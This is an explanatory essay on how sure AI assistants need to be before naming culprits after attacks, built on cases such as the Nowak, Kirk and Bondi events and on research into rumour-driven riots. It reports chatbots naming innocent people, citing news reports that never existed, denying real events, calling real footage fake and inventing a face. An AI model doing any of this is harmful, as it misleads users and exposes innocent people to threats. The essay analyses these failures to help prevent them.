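# How sure an AI assistant should be before it states a fact that could set off violence

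## The question, and how an assistant answers about events still unfolding

AI assistants are chatbots that run on large language models. People use them in private chats, in search engines and, on some social networks, in public posts. After an assassination, a mass killing or a riot, many users ask who did it, why they did it and what group they belong to. An answer to any of these questions is an *attribution claim*. People often want an answer before the police or the press have established anything, and a false one can bring threats or a mob to someone who had no part in the event.

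Christi Hill, a former police officer in the south of England, was in that position in June 2026. Her case arose from a killing in Southampton. Late on 3 December 2025, Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, and told the police that he himself was the victim of a racist attack. The officers who arrived handcuffed Nowak as he lay dying. On 1 June 2026 a judge sentenced Digwa to life imprisonment, and that night the public first saw the police bodycam footage of the arrest.

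Hampshire police did not name the officers in the footage, but social media users wrongly identified them as Hill and a former colleague, Tristan Parsons. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact traced the pictures in these posts to what appear to be old articles about nominations for a police bravery award (*Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*). In Full Fact's interview *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, Hill described one or two derogatory comments at first, then an onslaught from thousands of people four to five hours later.

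On 2 June the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that a male officer with no connection to the case had received death threats and had to relocate with his family (*Home Secretary response to Henry Nowak case*). Protesters clashed with police in Southampton the same day. On 3 June Hill wrote on LinkedIn that she had left the force in April 2024, some twenty months before Nowak died. By 4 June the force had moved her to a safe location, according to a Sky News report carried by Q Radio. The Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, confirmed to Full Fact that neither she nor Parsons had been at the scene. A month later the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating two officers for potential gross misconduct, but still did not name them.

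While the rumour was spreading, users of Elon Musk's social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, about the footage. *Police officers in hiding and false images* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that Grok's public replies affirmed that Hill was one of the officers. One post, apparently no longer online, began with "Public reports and identifications", named Hill and a second officer, and described a third as unidentified. The "public reports" can only have been guesses, since no official source had identified anyone. The wording looks careful because it credits the names to others and admits a gap, but a reader who came to Grok to check the rumour would have taken the reply as confirmation.

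Grok later produced text that acknowledged the error and blamed a "mistake in visual identification". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argued about an earlier Grok "apology" that a chatbot generates an apology when a user asks for one, so the text is not an admission by the company. X did not answer Full Fact's request for comment. The explanation is also doubtful, because the withdrawn post cited reports, and people across X had already attached Hill's name to the old photograph. Grok probably repeated the name they had supplied.

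People spread most of the false claims, and they did so before Grok. Hill said in her statement that her name and image were circulating on social media "and now" AI platforms. The false posts appeared in several languages, and some drew more than a million views. People also linked Hill to a doctored still from the footage, which a member of Parliament shared. Others published the home addresses of wrongly identified officers, according to GB News' *Police officer receives death threats after being wrongly identified*. Nobody has measured how much Grok added to the danger, and Hill would probably have faced abuse without it. She complained in particular that people were treating Grok as a fact-checking tool, and Grok repeated the rumour that many of them were using it to check.

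Mischa Gerrard, in *Trigger Events, Digital Amplification, and Anti-Immigration Mobilisation in the UK*, explains why naming the wrong culprit matters more than most factual errors. People need a target before they can act on their outrage, and a claim about who was responsible gives them one. Gerrard reasons from a handful of cases, including the 2024 Southport attack, and does not measure the effect of AI separately, but the mechanism is plausible. Should an assistant therefore need stronger evidence for a claim when an error could lead to violence? And how could a developer make it apply that standard without making it stop answering?

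Refusing to discuss the Nowak case in June 2026 would have been a poor answer, because it would have left people who asked about it with only the posts to rely on. Much about the case was beyond dispute: who killed Nowak, what the sentence was, what the footage showed, and that the police had not named the officers. Mahmood told Parliament that people were right to ask how the police had handled the situation.

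### From the training data to the reply

A language model learns from text that its developer collected up to some date, called the *knowledge cutoff*, so it has learned nothing about later events. To let it answer questions about those events, developers use *retrieval*, in which software searches the web or a social network and gives the model the results along with the user's question. The model then writes its answer using both. A rumour can enter at every stage of this process.

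A wrong answer can start from the training data, even when the data are accurate. A model with a cutoff in the autumn of 2025 has no trace of Nowak's death, but it may well have learned from articles about Hampshire officers and their bravery awards. Those articles were true when they appeared, and they contain the right force, a name and a rank, which is all a plausible wrong answer needs. Grok's false post called Hill "PC", for police constable, a rank she had given up more than two years earlier. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether that came from old training data or from the posts. Training data also contain older falsehoods, and a model may fit a new event to a familiar story about who commits such acts.

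The new rumour enters during retrieval. The software turns the user's question into a search query, and a user who has seen the rumour tends to include it in the question. If someone asks whether Christi Hill is the officer in the video, the query contains her name, and the posts that match best are the ones that accuse her. This problem is worst in an *information vacuum*, a period when many people want facts about an event and no trusted source has provided them. No reliable page with the officers' names existed in early June, so a search for their names could find only guesses. Grok was especially exposed. When an earlier version was released, Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Grok is integrated directly with X and can build its responses from users' posts there, unlike other chatbots that search the web.

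Next the system has to choose which results to believe, and it can easily mistake repetition for corroboration. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each independent report multiplies the odds of its being true by 1.5. Ten such reports bring the odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If nine of the ten merely copied the first, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Thousands of posts with the same old photograph are copies in this sense, but a system that counts posts will treat them as independent reports. A genuine source can also mislead when it is used as evidence for something it doesn't cover, as the authentic articles about the award show.

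The developer's choices strongly affect this stage. In July 2025 Grok published a series of antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed an update that had made it refer to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that, according to the company, the change was live for sixteen hours. The case concerns hate speech rather than a rumour about an event, but if the company's diagnosis is right, one change to what an assistant draws on can alter its public answers within a day.

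Finally, the model writes the reply piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. The model can drop the doubt in its sources, so that "some users claim" in the retrieved posts becomes "public reports name" in the answer. The developer's standing instructions, which the model receives with every question, influence the tone. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) noted that shortly before the antisemitic posts, xAI had instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The model can also add details that no source contains. After a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, X users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent in a picture. Grok apparently made up a face, which then circulated as a false lead. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images, told NPR (2026) that such enhancement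 tends to invent facial details and can produce a clear picture that is useless for identifying anyone.

A reply in a private chat reaches one person, who may pass it on, but a public reply on X is a post that users can share as proof. If the reply is wrong, the next search can retrieve it, and the assistant's own mistake then counts as another report. Gerrard emphasizes that the claim, the query, the answer and the harassment all take place through the same interface.

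### Thresholds, and the ways of not answering

The *standard of evidence* is how well supported a claim must be before the assistant states it as fact. It can be expressed as a *threshold*, the lowest probability of being true at which the assistant will state the claim as fact. An assistant with a 90% threshold would state as fact that Hill was at the scene if it put the probability at 95%, but not if it put it at 85%. With a 99% threshold, it would not state the claim as fact in either case.

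A probability threshold is useful only if the assistant is well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant gives each of a hundred claims an 80% chance of being true, about eighty are true. If only fifty-five are true, the assistant is overconfident, and an 80% threshold lets through forty-five false claims instead of the expected twenty or so.

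The reason to move the threshold would be *escalation risk*, the chance that a false statement about an event contributes to violence or threats against people. A *dangerous moment* is the period after an event when that risk is well above normal. In the Nowak case, this period began with the sentencing and the release of the footage, six months after the stabbing, so an assistant that was careful only in the hours after the stabbing would have missed it.

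When a claim falls short of the threshold, the assistant can still answer. *Withholding* means leaving out that one claim, saying that it is unconfirmed, and telling the user what is known. If a user asked on 2 June who the officers were, an assistant that withholds would reply that Hampshire police had not named them, that the names on social media had no official confirmation, and that the watchdog was investigating. *Refusal* means declining to deal with the question at all, as in "I can't discuss this case", which doesn't tell the user that the names are unconfirmed.

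*Over-refusal* is refusing to answer or withholding information when a plain answer is safe and well supported. An assistant would be over-refusing if it would not say who killed Henry Nowak after a court had convicted and sentenced Digwa. It would also be over-refusing if it had Hill's statement and the Police Federation's confirmation but still called her involvement "unconfirmed". By then the evidence supported a plain statement that she was not involved, which was also what protected her.

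A *false denial* is a claim that a real event did not happen. An assistant without retrieval and with a training cutoff before December 2025 might tell a user that no student named Henry Nowak had been killed in Southampton. It would be mistaking a gap in its training data for a fact about the world. The correct reply is that the event may have happened after its training data ends. A false denial is a false statement of fact, even though it can look cautious because it names no culprit, and someone who has watched the footage may see it as a cover-up.

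### Why this is a different matter from refusing to help an attacker

Developers also train assistants to refuse people who are planning violence. Those users mean harm, the information is dangerous because it is true and useful, and refusal is usually right. Most people who asked Grok about the footage presumably wanted to know what had happened. The answer was dangerous because it was false and many people might read it, and a more accurate answer would have removed much of the danger.

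Both problems arise when a user asks where a named officer lives. A correct address is more dangerous to the person who lives there than a wrong one, and even the strictest standard of evidence gives no reason to withhold it. The same is true of the real names of the two officers under investigation. A stricter standard would have protected Hill and Parsons, who were not there, but the officers who were there have to be protected by rules on privacy and harassment, which apply to accurate answers as much as to false ones.

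## How false reports have led to violence

Christi Hill had to go into hiding because of the rumour about her. Two years earlier, after a knife attack in Southport, a seaside town north of Liverpool, people on social media accused a man who did not exist. Nobody could attack him, but a crowd attacked a mosque the next evening. Southport is probably the best documented case of a riot that followed a false claim about who was responsible for an attack. The police, two parliamentary committees and several research groups have examined it, and they disagree about how much the rumour mattered.

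### From the stabbing to the mosque

Just before noon on 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class with a knife. He killed three girls aged six, seven and nine and injured eight more children and two adults, according to BBC News' *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. Police soon had a suspect in custody, but the law kept them and the press from naming him because he was a minor. The public did not know who the killer was for three days.

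People began posting claims about the attacker's identity within hours of the stabbing. Loucaides's *Inside the far-right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots* puts one of the earliest false posts at 16:49. In it, an activist on X shared a LinkedIn screenshot in which a man who said two of his children were at the class called the attacker a migrant. The activist then added a name, Ali al-Shakati, and said he was an asylum seeker who had come by boat the year before, was known to mental health services and was on an "MI6 watch list". All of this was false. The activist later deleted the post and told the Daily Mail that others had shared the name before. ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024) pointed out that the watch list could not be right, because MI5 handles domestic terrorism. A careful reader could have caught that mistake without knowing anything about the stabbing.

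Channel3Now, a website that mostly covered violent incidents and had fewer than 3,500 followers on X, then published the name in an article, which made the story look like news. End Wokeness, an X account with 2.8 million followers, was among those that cited the article. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, traced an earlier version of the website to an address in Pakistan. In ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack*, Sunder Katwala, who runs the think tank British Future, said that some of the key actors were probably just generating traffic, possibly for money, and that committed far-right activists then spread the story further. Channel3Now withdrew the article and apologised, but the name had already spread widely.

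In *Fomenting Civil War?*, Krusch (2024) traced the false name to Channel3Now, but ISD and Loucaides both describe an earlier post, so the website probably copied it. Someone also doctored a Guardian-style headline to include the name. An assistant that searched for the attacker's identity that evening would have found an article formatted as a news report, many posts that cited it, and no page with the true name.

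By three the next afternoon, ISD had counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X, from over 18,000 accounts. X listed it as a trending topic, and TikTok was still suggesting it as a search about nine hours after the police announced it was wrong. In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reports that false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X up to 9 August. An impression is one display of a post, so the figure includes repeat views and views by people who didn't believe the claims. The committee also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion for the false name. That figure, about twenty-five times the population of Britain, is the sum of the follower counts of everyone who used the name.

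Krusch reports that an X user with over 400,000 followers posted that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant, and that post had 6.8 million views by 8 August. The same user's follow-up, which included the invented name and the boat, had 1.4 million, so the claim about the group was viewed far more often than the claim about the individual.

Soon after the killings, someone set up a Telegram group called Southport Wake Up, where false claims about the attack appeared alongside the location of the town's mosque. Far-right figures passed on calls for a protest on the mosque's street, St Luke's Road, which is next to the scene of the stabbing. At about half past five on 30 July, Nigel Farage, the leader of the party Reform UK, posted a video in which he wondered whether the truth was being withheld from the public. A stricter standard of evidence for statements of fact would not cover a question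 like this, because it makes no factual claim.

Serena Kennedy, the chief constable of Merseyside, described the evening to MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). About 1,000 people came to a vigil for the victims. Some 70 others, who Kennedy thought were clearly not there to mourn, gathered outside the town hall and set off towards the mosque at 19:40. Officers guessed where they were going and formed a line around the mosque, which had people inside. The violence began within seven minutes of the group's arrival. Kennedy believed the group meant to get in and injure the people there. The crowd threw bricks and set fire to a police van, and more than 50 officers were injured, according to The Lead's *Southport riots, two-tier policing claims rejected and an information vacuum*.

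The riots continued after a judge allowed the press, on 1 August, to name the suspect, Axel Rudakubana, a Briton born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents who were not Muslim. That weekend crowds attacked hotels that housed asylum seekers in several towns. The Home Affairs Committee later counted 246 events across the country, 88 of them significant. It reported 1,804 arrests by the following January and 302 injured officers. Kennedy said the police in Merseyside recorded about 170 hate crimes that week, when they would normally expect about 130.

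The choice of a mosque as the target is the best evidence that the rumour had an effect. Nothing true about the attacker linked him to a mosque, and neighbours described his family as heavily involved with a local church. People who went to St Luke's Road to punish Muslims for the stabbing were acting on a falsehood, or at least using one as an excuse. It is harder to say which, and the difference matters because people who only need an excuse can find another one.

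### Bangladesh and India

Somebody invented the false name given for the Southport attacker, but many who repeated it probably thought it was true. In Bangladesh, the false claims were closer to frame-ups. *Impact of Social Media Posts in Real life Violence* (Naher and Minar, 2018) collects press reports of five attacks on religious minorities there, each of which began with an accusation that a member of the minority had insulted Islam on Facebook.

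| Place and date | Accusation | What emerged later | Buildings hit, people hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramu, September 2012 | A Buddhist man's page showed a burning Quran | Someone had doctored a screenshot; the man had not posted the picture | 12 temples and monasteries, 50 houses |
| Pabna, November 2013 | A Hindu schoolboy ran a page that insulted the Prophet | The page existed but had no link to the boy | More than 25 houses; about 150 families fled |
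| Comilla, April 2014 | Two Hindu youths had written insulting comments | Both denied it, and no clear evidence turned up | At least 28 houses |
| Brahmanbaria, October 2016 | A Hindu man had posted a picture mocking the Kaaba | A local rival had reportedly opened the account in the man's name | More than 150 homes, at least 15 temples; at least 20 hurt |
| Rangpur, November 2017 | A Hindu man had defamed the Prophet | Police found no such post on the man's Facebook | At least 30 houses; 1 dead, 20 hurt |

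The supposed evidence came from Facebook, but much of it spread elsewhere. In Pabna, people handed out photocopies of what they said was a Facebook page, and an eyewitness recalled that nobody got the chance to ask whether it was fake. In Comilla, leaflets circulated for several days before a call came from the loudspeakers of a religious school and a crowd of nearly 3,000 set out. In Rangpur, the attack came five days after the post. An assistant would have had time to help or do harm in both Comilla and Rangpur.

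The authorities sometimes made false reports more believable. After the Brahmanbaria post, the police arrested the man whose name was on the account, and a court sent him to prison. People could have taken this as confirmation that he had written the post. But an arrest shows only that the police suspect someone, and an assistant that treated this one as proof would have repeated a false accusation against a man who had been framed.

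Naher and Minar chose cases that ended in violence, so their list can't show how many faked posts people ignored. It does show that the violence spread beyond the one or two people accused to their neighbours, whose houses the crowds burned.

Naher and Minar briefly mention a WhatsApp message in India that led angry crowds to kill seven people. In 2017 and 2018, warnings that gangs were stealing children spread through WhatsApp there, and mobs in several states killed people who were passing through. One popular clip, which showed men on a motorcycle snatching a boy, came from a child-safety film made in Karachi. Someone had cut the ending, in which the men bring the boy back. On 1 July 2018, a crowd in the village of Rainpada, in Maharashtra, killed five men from a nomadic community after one of them apparently spoke to a child.

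The villagers in Rainpada feared a crime that they thought was about to happen, though none had taken place. A dangerous moment may therefore begin without any event that a newspaper would report. The messages described a type of person, an outsider near children, without naming anyone, so the crowd had to find someone who fit.

### What theories of rumour explain

The classic account of why such stories spread is *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who had studied rumours in the United States during the Second World War. They proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

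R ~ i × a

Allport and Postman's formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so there is no rumour if either is zero. After the Southport stabbing, the importance was very high and nobody could reduce it, so ambiguity was the only factor that a police force, a newspaper or an assistant could work on. Allport and Postman gave no units for either quantity, so the formula can guide thinking but can't be used to measure rumour. It also covers only how much rumour there will be, not whether people will blame an asylum seeker or an accident such as a gas leak.

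In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani treated rumour as something people do together when they need to understand a situation and can't learn enough from the usual channels. They pool what they know, guess at the rest and keep the version that seems to fit. Some of these versions turn out to be true. On this account, false rumours are mostly honest errors that arise when people want more news than they can get.

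Donald Horowitz's *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) compares about 150 riots, mostly in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union. The rumours that precede them typically report aggression by the group that is about to be attacked, such as an army on its way, a mutilated woman, poisoned water or a desecrated shrine. These rumours make an attack look like self-defence, and they are hard to check because they often concern something done in secret. Horowitz thought that they survive because they are more useful than the truth to people who are preparing to attack. That makes them closer to propaganda than to error, even when the people who pass them on believe them.

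If people repeat a rumour because they lack news, as Shibutani argues, a reliable account should displace it. If they repeat it because it justifies what they already want to do, as Horowitz argues, they will dismiss the account or call it a cover-up. Southport offers some support to both. The police had said the name was wrong nearly eight hours before the group set off for the mosque, and the belief that the attacker was a Muslim migrant persisted after his real identity was published, along with a theory that this identity was a cover-up. The 70 people outside the town hall seem to fit Horowitz's explanation. But Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, told Full Fact that many of those who shared the claims were ordinary people trying to make sense of a terrible event (*What role did misinformation play in riots after the Southport stabbings?*, 2024). These people seem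 to fit Shibutani's explanation, and an assistant has a much better chance of influencing them. They also carry a rumour from the activists to everyone else.

### What researchers have measured

Case studies can show that a rumour came before a riot, but not what would have happened without the rumour. A few researchers have tried to get closer to an answer, each with a different approach.

For *Rumor Has It* (2017), Kelly Greenhill and Ben Oppenheim surveyed people in parts of Thailand and the Philippines with active insurgencies to find out who believes rumours. Gender, education and income did little to explain who accepted a rumour. Belief depended more on whether the rumour fitted the person's view of the world, how threatened the person felt, and whether they had heard it before. The study covered unverified information in general, some of which may have been true, and it measured belief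 rather than violence. The finding about repetition still matters for assistants, because each time one repeats a rumour, even with a hedge, a user hears it again.

Sumitra Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and Niloufer Siddiqui went beyond belief in rumours and studied approval of violence. Their *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* reports experiments in India and Pakistan in which randomly chosen people received a correction of a rumour of the kind that has set off mob attacks. The correction reduced support for vigilantism. Because the correction was assigned at random, the result is good evidence that the factual claim itself matters, and that people do not simply stay hostile and find another reason for it. The experiments measured what people told interviewers, though, and someone who says a mob was justified would not necessarily join one.

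The best known study of a medium's effect on violence is David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), on the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages and not others, largely by chance, so Yanagizawa-Drott could compare how many people local courts later prosecuted in otherwise similar villages. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the participation in the violence. Much of the effect came through neighbouring villages, where people took part without having heard the station well themselves. Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted perpetrators, had earlier argued that the radio's influence was marginal and that most men joined under pressure from people they knew. RTLM was a campaign of incitement backed by the state, which makes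 it a poor model for a chatbot that names the wrong person by mistake.

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied a case closer to the British riots. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), they used posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD to gauge weekly hostility toward refugees in Germany. When hostility on Facebook rose, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. During major outages of Facebook or the local internet connection, that difference largely disappeared. The outages make the finding persuasive because losing a connection does not in itself end people's anger at refugees. But while some of the posts contained false claims, many expressed hatred without them, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

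For *The X factor*, a study of the Southport riots, Lopes Buarque (2026) collected by hand every post that two verified X accounts made between 4 July and 4 August 2024. One account belonged to a far-right party, and the other was among the first to share false information about the attacker. Posts that illustrated racist conspiracy theories received about 30% more amplification than the accounts' other posts, measured by comparing views with likes, shares and comments. This result is about the posts' reach rather than violence, and it comes from only two accounts.

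Nobody has measured how much one false attribution claim adds to the chance that someone gets hurt, which is what a developer would most like to know. The experiment in India and Pakistan suggests that the effect is not zero. The Rwandan and German studies suggest that a medium can affect the level of violence enough to matter, though it doesn't explain most of the violence.

### Networks and grievances

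There is a respectable case that this focus on rumours is misplaced. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, interviewed over 330 people from the police service about the 2024 disorder. It found in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that the causes were complex, that most of those who took part lived locally, and that disaffected individuals and influencers had done more to incite them than organised extremists. Norfolk's police and crime commissioner summarised the main causes as deprivation, austerity, migration policy and falling trust in the police. The inspectorate did think that the speed and volume of online content had fuelled the spread of the disorder.

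The Children's Commissioner's *Children's involvement in the 2024 riots* reports that children charged with offences talked about curiosity, the thrill of the moment and old grievances against the police. They did not give online misinformation as their reason for joining in. YJLC's *The Involvement of Children in the 2024 UK Riots* notes that there were only 14 of them, and teenagers facing court have reasons to describe a riot as an impulse. That alone doesn't justify discounting their accounts, but the accounts don't explain why the riots started, and a rumour can draw a crowd that teenagers then join for other reasons.

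The most detailed evidence comes from Behavioural Research UK's *Response to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee Inquiry*, which reconstructs the disorder in Hanley, Bristol and Tamworth from video, interviews and police records. Its findings are preliminary. In riots the researchers had studied before, violence usually built up over hours as the crowd and the police reacted to each other. In August 2024 it started almost as soon as the main group arrived, with hardly any placards and no speeches, and the researchers concluded that people had come to attack. The hotels in Hanley and Tamworth had both been the subject of local controversy before the riots.

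The same reconstruction describes how a rumour led marchers to attack an Islamic centre in Hanley on 3 August. About 200 people had already tried to reach a district with a large Asian community and had made several attempts to attack the hotel. By early afternoon their march had ended in a shouting match near the town hall, with some 100 police keeping the two sides apart. At around 14:30 a rumour spread on social media that "Asian youths" had stabbed one of the marchers. Many of them left to attack a mosque, and by about 15:00 they were throwing missiles at an Islamic centre on the way. These people were already hostile to Muslims, but the rumour gave them a target and a reason to act immediately.

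Northern Ireland is the clearest case for looking beyond the event that triggers violence. Riots broke out in Ballymena in June 2025 after allegations of a sexual assault involving two Romanian-speaking teenagers. The Committee on the Administration of Justice, a human rights organisation in Belfast, found that anti-immigration networks on Facebook, Telegram and other platforms had been active long before the riots and stayed active after press coverage faded. In Gerrard's summary of the findings, the allegations gave these networks something to organise around. If that is right, an assistant that answered every question about the allegations perfectly would not have removed the networks or most of the danger.

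*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes unrest as a sequence in which long-term causes build up and a trigger sets them off, and warns against calling the trigger "the cause". This description seems to fit these cases best. Grievances and networks largely determine whether a place is ready for violence, but the false claim can affect when the violence starts and who suffers, such as the people in the mosque. The claim is also the part of the process that an assistant can influence within hours.

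### What marks a risky claim

Most false claims about crimes don't lead to violence. The day before the Southport stabbing, social media users spread a false rumour that the suspects in the killing of Anita Rose, a woman from Suffolk, were Somali. One of the accounts that amplified it, Europe Invasion, also pushed the Southport story, but the Anita Rose rumour didn't set off a national wave of riots. Any list of warning signs drawn from Southport, Ramu and Rainpada is based on cases that ended in violence, and it will also fit many that didn't. A developer can use the features below to judge where an error would do the most harm, but not how likely violence is.

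The claim may identify a person, as the posts about Hill did, or only a group. The danger to a group is easy to underrate because no individual seems to be at risk. "The attacker was a Muslim migrant" is less specific than a name and address, but it exposed far more people and was the version that spread furthest. In Bangladesh, people took a claim about one person as a claim about a community, without anyone having to say so. An assistant that guards only against naming individuals would miss most of the cases in this section.

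In each case, people also felt they had to respond immediately to a new injury or the fear of one, such as the deaths of children, an insult to something sacred or a threat to children. The injury can be old if people have only just seen it, as with the footage of Henry Nowak's arrest, and in the Indian villages it was imaginary.

For a false report to lead to violence, the people it angers must also have a target within reach. The Southport mosque was close to the scene of the stabbing, and everyone in town could find the asylum hotels. A false claim about a foreign head of state may make people just as angry, but they can't get to him. The target within reach need not have any connection with the claim, so it is hard to tell from the wording of a question whether there is one. For example, a user might ask whether the attacker was Muslim without mentioning the mosque nearby.

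Finally, the people concerned have no account of the event that they trust. Sometimes the official account doesn't answer their questions, as on the first evening in Southport, when the police gave the suspect's age and said that he came from Cardiff. The police and then a court later gave fuller accounts, but some people believed these were part of the deception. Publishing the facts supplies the missing information, but it does not end the rumour for those people.

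## What assistants get wrong in the hours after an attack

Journalists and researchers have recorded dozens of wrong answers from assistants about recent attacks and the unrest that followed them. Some name an innocent person as the culprit. Others deny that the attack took place, or dismiss real footage of it as old or staged. The errors have different causes, and a stricter standard of evidence for claims about who carried out an attack would prevent only some of them.

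### The wrong person

On 10 September 2025, a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. The authorities named a suspect two days later. In the meantime, a rumour spread on X that the killer was Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah, and users asked Grok whether it was true. Grok replied that Mallinson was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) pointed out that none of the three had reported this. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker who was in Toronto, where he lived, at the time of the shooting. The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025) reported that he was "shocked" by the thousands of posts that called him the culprit.

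CBS News counted ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before the governor of Utah named Tyler Robinson. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but by then X users were sharing the wrong person's name and face.

The Mallinson reply would have looked well supported to anyone who judged it by its sources. A rule requiring two or three major news organisations behind an attribution claim would not have stopped it unless the software also checked that their reports existed. The reply is worse than the one about Christi Hill, which cited vague "public reports" as the source of her name.

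Google's AI Overview, a summary that sometimes appears above search results, falsely identified Hunter Kozak as the person the FBI was looking for. Kozak was the last person to ask Kirk a question before the shooting. CBS News found the error in a search for Kozak's name on the Thursday evening, and it was gone by the next morning. Google suggested that its systems might have misinterpreted web content or missed some context. Many articles about the shooting would have mentioned both Kozak and the FBI's search, so the software may have wrongly connected the two. Because the search contained only Kozak's name, a safeguard that checked only for questions about the culprit would have missed the error.

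The errors continued after Robinson's name was public. Grok described him as a registered Republican in one reply and as a nonpartisan voter in others, while the voter rolls showed no party affiliation. A claim about a shooter's politics is also an attribution claim, and by then many people cared as much about Robinson's politics as about his name.

### Denials that the event happened

On the day after Kirk's death, CBS News found a dozen Grok posts that said he was alive. In one reply, Grok called the video of the shooting a "meme edit" with effects added for comedy. An X account run by the AI search company Perplexity also replied that Kirk was alive. In another post, since deleted, it described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that the White House statement on his death was fabricated. Perplexity removed the account from X and told CBS News that it lacked improvements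 made to the company's main product.

Grok was naming a suspect in a murder while telling people that the victim was fine. It writes each reply separately, based on the question and posts it is given, so its replies can contradict each other. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI and media at Penn State University, told CBS News that if enough people are questioning a death, a chatbot may pick up the doubt.

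A more thoroughly investigated denial followed the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, by United States forces on 3 January 2026. That morning, the magazine WIRED put the same question about the raid to the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to Perplexity, according to its account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen". Perplexity's answer suggested that any such reports came from misinformation. Marcus noted in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make the error.

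WIRED called the wrong answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. It asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid and got a correct answer, which ChatGPT had found by searching the web. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the centre argued that the model's training could hardly have changed in two days, so the first failure was probably a decision not to search. Assistants use automated routing to decide which questions need a search, because searching takes time and computing power. The much greater coverage by 5 January might have helped ChatGPT answer correctly. But two other assistants avoided the error on the morning of the raid, which suggests that the news could already be found.

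Perplexity's explanation is more worrying. A spokesperson told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources. A model trained before an assassination or sudden military raid is likely to classify a question about it as implausible. If the system gives such questions fewer resources, it will tend to do so when a search is most needed.

### Real footage called fake

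The London police published a video of the crowd at the "Unite the Kingdom" rally on 13 September 2025. When asked about it, Grok said the footage appeared to come from an anti-lockdown protest in Trafalgar Square on 26 September 2020. According to The Guardian, the Daily Telegraph columnist Allison Pearson shared the answer with the words "This was my suspicion" and asked whether the police had passed off old clashes as new ones. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the ‘Unite the Kingdom’ rally* (2025) confirmed that the video was filmed at the junction of Whitehall and Horse Guards Avenue on the day of the rally.

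Grok's false claim received two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. It gave people who already distrusted the police a reason to think the police were lying to them, even though it contained no accusation of violence. The answer was hedged with "appears to be", but the exact date and place it gave probably added more credibility than the hedge removed.

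Three months later, attackers killed 15 people at a Jewish festival on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A verified video shows a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wresting a gun from one of them. The Star's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reported that Grok described this video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it. Grok also identified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage of Hamas, and another scene from the attack as footage of a cyclone. It corrected the cyclone claim only after a second user pressed it to look again.

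After the Bondi attack, conspiracy theorists claimed that a survivor was an actor with faked injuries. Users shared a Grok reply that labelled a genuine photograph of the man's bloodied face "staged" or "fake". A pro-Kremlin network also circulated a deepfake that seemed to show a survivor staging his injuries. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) reports that it had more than ten million views. The Independent reported that Grok called a deepfake of the attack authentic. Since Grok both rejected a real image and accepted a fake one, making an assistant more suspicious of all images would only replace one kind of error with the other.

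Corrections did not always last. Grok repeated a false story from a new website that a man called Edward Crabtree was the hero of the attack. It later described the story as AI-generated fake news, but Startup Daily found that Grok still occasionally presented it as true hours afterwards. The contradictory replies about Kirk show the same problem, since a correction in one conversation does not reach the others.

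### Invented faces

The face that Grok made up for the immigration agent who shot Renee Good in January 2026 soon circulated with the name Steve Grove. It's unclear where the name came from, and there is no evidence that Grok supplied it. NPR reported that at least two men with no link to the shooting became targets of public anger. One was Steven Grove, a Missouri gun shop owner who woke to find his Facebook page under attack, and the other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The picture may have made the name more believable, because people could compare the face with photographs of real men.

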